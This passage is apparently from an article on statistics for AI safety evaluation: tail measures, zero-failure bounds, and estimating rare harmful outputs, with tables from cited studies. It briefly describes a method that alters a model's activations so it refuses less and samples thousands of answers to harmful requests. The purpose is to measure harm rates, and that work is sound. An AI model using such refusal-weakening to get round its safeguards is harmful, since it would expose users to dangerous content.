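draws = [cvar(rng.choice(rates, len(rates))) for _ in range(10_000)]
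low, high = np.percentile(draws, [2.5, 97.5])
```

If the evaluator made enough attempts to know each prompt's harm rate precisely, the results are:

| Measure | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 98th percentile | 0.01 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 99th percentile | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 0.2 | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Average over the worst 2% | 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

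The 98th percentile is unstable because it falls exactly where the scores jump from 0 to 0.5. CVaR changes more gradually, since each extra failing prompt adds a little to the average until failures fill the chosen fraction.

Tied scores can make CVaR wrong. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) defines it as the average of the scores at or above the 95th percentile, which works when few scores are equal. In the example the 95th percentile is 0, so every prompt is at or above it and the formula returns the overall mean, 0.01. Averaging only the scores above the percentile gives 0.5, and averaging the top 50 prompts gives the correct 0.2. The code avoids this because it counts prompts instead of comparing scores with a cut-off.

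Too few attempts per prompt can make the tail look worse than it is, because sorting favors prompts that failed unusually often by chance. With ten attempts each, the average failure rate over the worst 1% would be about 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the highest observed rate would typically be about 0.8. With one attempt each, the average over the worst 1% would be about 0.91. An evaluator can remove this inflation by choosing the worst prompts with one set of attempts and scoring them with a fresh set.

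A simpler figure is the share of prompts whose harm rate exceeds a limit chosen in advance. With a limit of 0.1, that is 20 prompts in 1,000, or 2%, with a Wilson interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. The share measures how common the bad prompts are and CVaR measures how bad they are, so a report needs both. If the set mixes ordinary and adversarial prompts, each group needs its own figures.

### When no failures appear

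Many safety tests end with no harmful answers at all, which makes the mean, SD, percentiles and CVaR all 0. The number of tests still sets a limit on how high the true rate could be. If each independent test has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n**

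The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit it gives is slightly too high when n is small. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an upper limit of 13.9% for no events in 20, where 3/n gives 15%. (The Wilson limit of 16% for 20 cheap tasks was higher mainly because it came from a two-sided interval.) The same formula works for other confidence levels. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests trained control policies, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

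Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to published safety benchmarks. No harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, would put the upper limit at 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest set in the comparison, it would be 0.14%. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would pass without a single failure:

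| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Current benchmarks are large enough to rule out common failures but not rare ones. A clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but it cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 23%. Kaur argues that for sufficiently rare harms, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

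The bound depends on what counts as one test. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports bad responses on four of 328 prompts. Each prompt had five responses, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of bad ones. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was bad, the share of bad responses could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

The same distinction applies when there are no failures. If 1,000 prompts with ten attempts each produce no harm, the upper limit on the average harm rate for those prompts is about 3 in 10,000. For new prompts of the same kind, the safe sample size to use is the 1,000 prompts, which gives a limit of about 3 in 1,000. Both limits apply to the average, so individual prompts can have much higher rates. For example, an average of 0.3% could mean that 0.6% of prompts produce harm half the time and the rest never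 do.

Kaur counts a hundred variations on one attack as a single test when an expert bases each variation on the last reply. A test also has to be able to find harm. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it would succeed equally often on both, its failure is not evidence either way. Kaur therefore recommends trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and notes that almost no laboratories publish the results of this check.

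Finally, the bound covers only prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks aim to imitate attackers, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but 3/n from such a set isn't an upper bound on harm in ordinary use.

### Estimating small probabilities of harm

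A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, will produce one harmful answer a day on average. Testing each prompt once or twice can't detect such a rate.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing one answer per prompt can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, they took the model's most predictable answer, then drew 10,000 answers at random. Another model graded every answer.

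| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on single answers but differed by ten percentage points after 10,000.

The right-hand column depends heavily on the grader. If it wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, a perfectly safe model would have at least one "harmful" answer on 63% of the requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. The same grader found harm on only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that grading errors can't fully explain the results. But anyone who repeats this test should have people check a sample of the rare answers marked harmful.

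Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the team used *importance sampling*, which estimates a rare event by making it common and then correcting for the change:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations so that it refuses less often.
2. Draw answers from the unsafe version and grade them.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.
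4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers drawn.

Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers out of 500, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0005, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would produce no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

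In the team's tests, the method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and the unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason step by step before answering.

The wording of a request strongly affected its estimated probability of harm. The team had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For Phi-4, one request's estimated harm probability was about one in a million as originally worded and 0.19 in its most harmful paraphrase. A benchmark with one wording per request can therefore miss a serious failure even if it measures the harm probability for that wording perfectly.

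With estimates for many prompts, an evaluator can also predict the worst case among new ones. If a share F of prompts have a harm rate at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − F^n. In the 1,000-prompt example, F is 0.98 for a limit of 0.1, so 100 new prompts have an 87% chance of including at least one above that limit. Angell and colleagues tested this by using 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. The split was random, so most requests probably had paraphrases in both parts, and predicting results for entirely new requests would be harder.

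For even rarer events, an estimate can be zero even though the true probability is positive. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of a very small model, with one to four layers. They studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for such inputs often found none and returned an estimate of exactly 0.

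Parulekar and Liu's method reaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be the result of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before, which is easy to measure. The method was often the most accurate when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer the older method, so a report should state whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low.

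### Published percentiles of harm

Published results rarely include full distributions of harm scores, but Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) report most of one in *Beyond Average Safety*, a study of how to keep fine-tuning from damaging a model's safety behaviour. They point out that a limit on average damage allows severe damage on a few prompts if the other prompts offset it. The 1,000-prompt example would satisfy any limit above 0.01 on the mean. Their method instead limits the share of safety examples that get worse by more than a set amount.

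Each model answered 700 harmful prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. The published results include the percentiles of these probabilities and the share of answers that scored above 0.4. The table shows three versions of Qwen-3.5-4B: the original, one after safety training, and one after further training on a task in which half the examples were harmful. The IQRs are calculated from the published quartiles.

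| | Original | After safety training | After harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 0.4 | 43% | 35% | 55% |
| 10th percentile | 0.161 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| 25th percentile | 0.248 | 0.164 | 0.227 |
| Median | 0.365 | 0.296 | 0.446 |
| 75th percentile | 0.531 | 0.504 | 0.705 |
| 90th percentile | 0.707 | 0.738 | 0.890 |
| 95th percentile | 0.824 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
| 99th percentile | 0.938 | 0.961 | 0.992 |
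| IQR | 0.283 | 0.340 | 0.478 |

Safety training lowered the share of scores above 0.4, the median and both quartiles, but the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles rose slightly. The IQR also rose, but this was unrelated to the rise in those percentiles. It rose because the lower quartile, at the safer end, fell by 0.084 while the upper quartile fell by only 0.027. Harmful training also raised the IQR, because the upper quartile rose much more than the lower one. A reader who saw only the IQRs would think that both kinds of training had made the model worse.

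The increases in the upper percentiles after safety training are small, and the 99th percentile depends on about seven prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab report variation between training runs for the fine-tuned models but no intervals for the sampling of prompts, so the increases could be noise. Each score measures the classifier's confidence that one answer is harmful, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model would produce harm in 90% of attempts or that the harm is severe.

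Abhishek and colleagues gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three AI judges scored the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The team combined these scores into a harm score H between 0 and 1 for each prompt. Their main measure is CVaR, the average H over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

On the 0-to-1 scale, ten of the 11 models had a CVaR above 0.96, which made them hard to tell apart. The team therefore converted the scores to −log(1 − H), which has no practical upper limit. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.994 and 0.998 on the first scale, and 5.3 and 8.4 on the second. The conversion separates the models, but it also gives a lot of weight to differences between nearly certain harms, and readers may disagree with that weighting.

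The team redrew the prompts 10,000 times, using the same redrawn set for every model each time, and calculated the difference in CVaR between each pair of models. For 44 of the 55 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference excluded 0. Redrawing the prompts jointly is the right way to compare tails on shared prompts, for the same reason that paired differences are better for comparing means.

The results are weaker evidence for the claim that averages hide tail risk. The mean and CVaR rank the 11 models in the same order, except that they swap Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap on both measures. GPT-OSS-120B ranks ahead of DeepSeek-Chat on both measures, and the interval for their difference in CVaR includes 0, although Abhishek and colleagues present the pair as a case where CVaR changes the decision. On these prompts, CVaR mainly adds information about how bad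 the worst answers are.

### The case against tail measures

Any measure of the tail uses only a small part of the data. The most serious problems arise when evaluators try to estimate the *shape* of the tail, meaning how quickly scores become rarer as they get more extreme. The usual method takes the scores above a high threshold and fits a curve in which the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than y is

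**(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the *tail index*, sets the shape. In the limit as ξ approaches 0, the chance falls exponentially with distance above the threshold, and only about one in 22,000 scores above the threshold exceeds it by more than 10σ. With ξ = 1, one in 11 does. A negative ξ means that the scores have a fixed upper limit.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the tail index provides information about language models that simpler measures don't. Four open models completed prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, and a classifier scored each completion from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Before the main runs, Zhou set rules for accepting a result, and three apparent findings failed them.

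A pilot with 2,000 prompts compared a model with a version of itself that had random noise added to its inputs. The tail index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot calculated each index from the top 5% of scores, only 100 per version. By the formula Zhou gives, the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, so a difference of 0.28 could easily have arisen by chance. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 would take about 31,400 prompts per model.

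The second false finding came from the limits of the scale. With 30,000 prompts, all four models had tail indices between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails. But the classifier's scores can't exceed 1, and the most toxic completions piled up just below that limit, so the curve fitted badly for three of the four models. Zhou converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which removes the limit. The curve then fitted all four models at the 99th percentile, and the tail indices were between −0.18 and 0, with no sign of heavy tails.

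The third result depended on the choice of threshold. On the converted scale, two models seemed to differ in tail shape when the threshold was the 97th percentile, but not at the other four thresholds Zhou tried. An evaluator who reported only the 97th percentile would have presented the difference as a new finding.

Zhou's study shows that a benchmark of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts can't support claims about tail shape. It doesn't show that tail shape never matters. Only one pair of models was similar enough in both mean and tail average for a fair test, and that test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10.

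These problems don't rule out CVaR, which Zhou calls tail value at risk. Averaging the tail requires neither a fitted curve nor a prediction about scores more extreme than those in the sample. Zhou considers it the appropriate choice for the toxicity scores because the tail index added nothing to it. In the 1,000-prompt example, all 20 bad prompts have the same harm rate, so there is no tail shape to estimate, but their average is still 0.5.

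Tail averages are sensitive to grading errors, which tend to collect at the top of a list sorted by harm. With 1,000 prompts, the worst 2% is 20 answers, so 20 answers wrongly marked as harmful could produce an alarming CVaR for a safe model. Twenty answers are few enough for someone to read in full before publication.

The choice of fraction also affects the result. In the example, CVaR is 0.5 for the worst 1% or 2%, 0.2 for the worst 5% and 0.1 for the worst 10%, so a developer could make the model look safer by choosing a larger fraction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to different levels of caution, does not settle how to choose the fraction for a particular use and describes this as a general problem with CVaR. The fraction may affect rankings less than it affects the values. When Abhishek and colleagues used the worst 10% or 2.5%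 instead of 5%, the order of their 11 models hardly changed. An evaluator can fix the fraction before the test and also publish CVaR for two or three others, which requires no new data.
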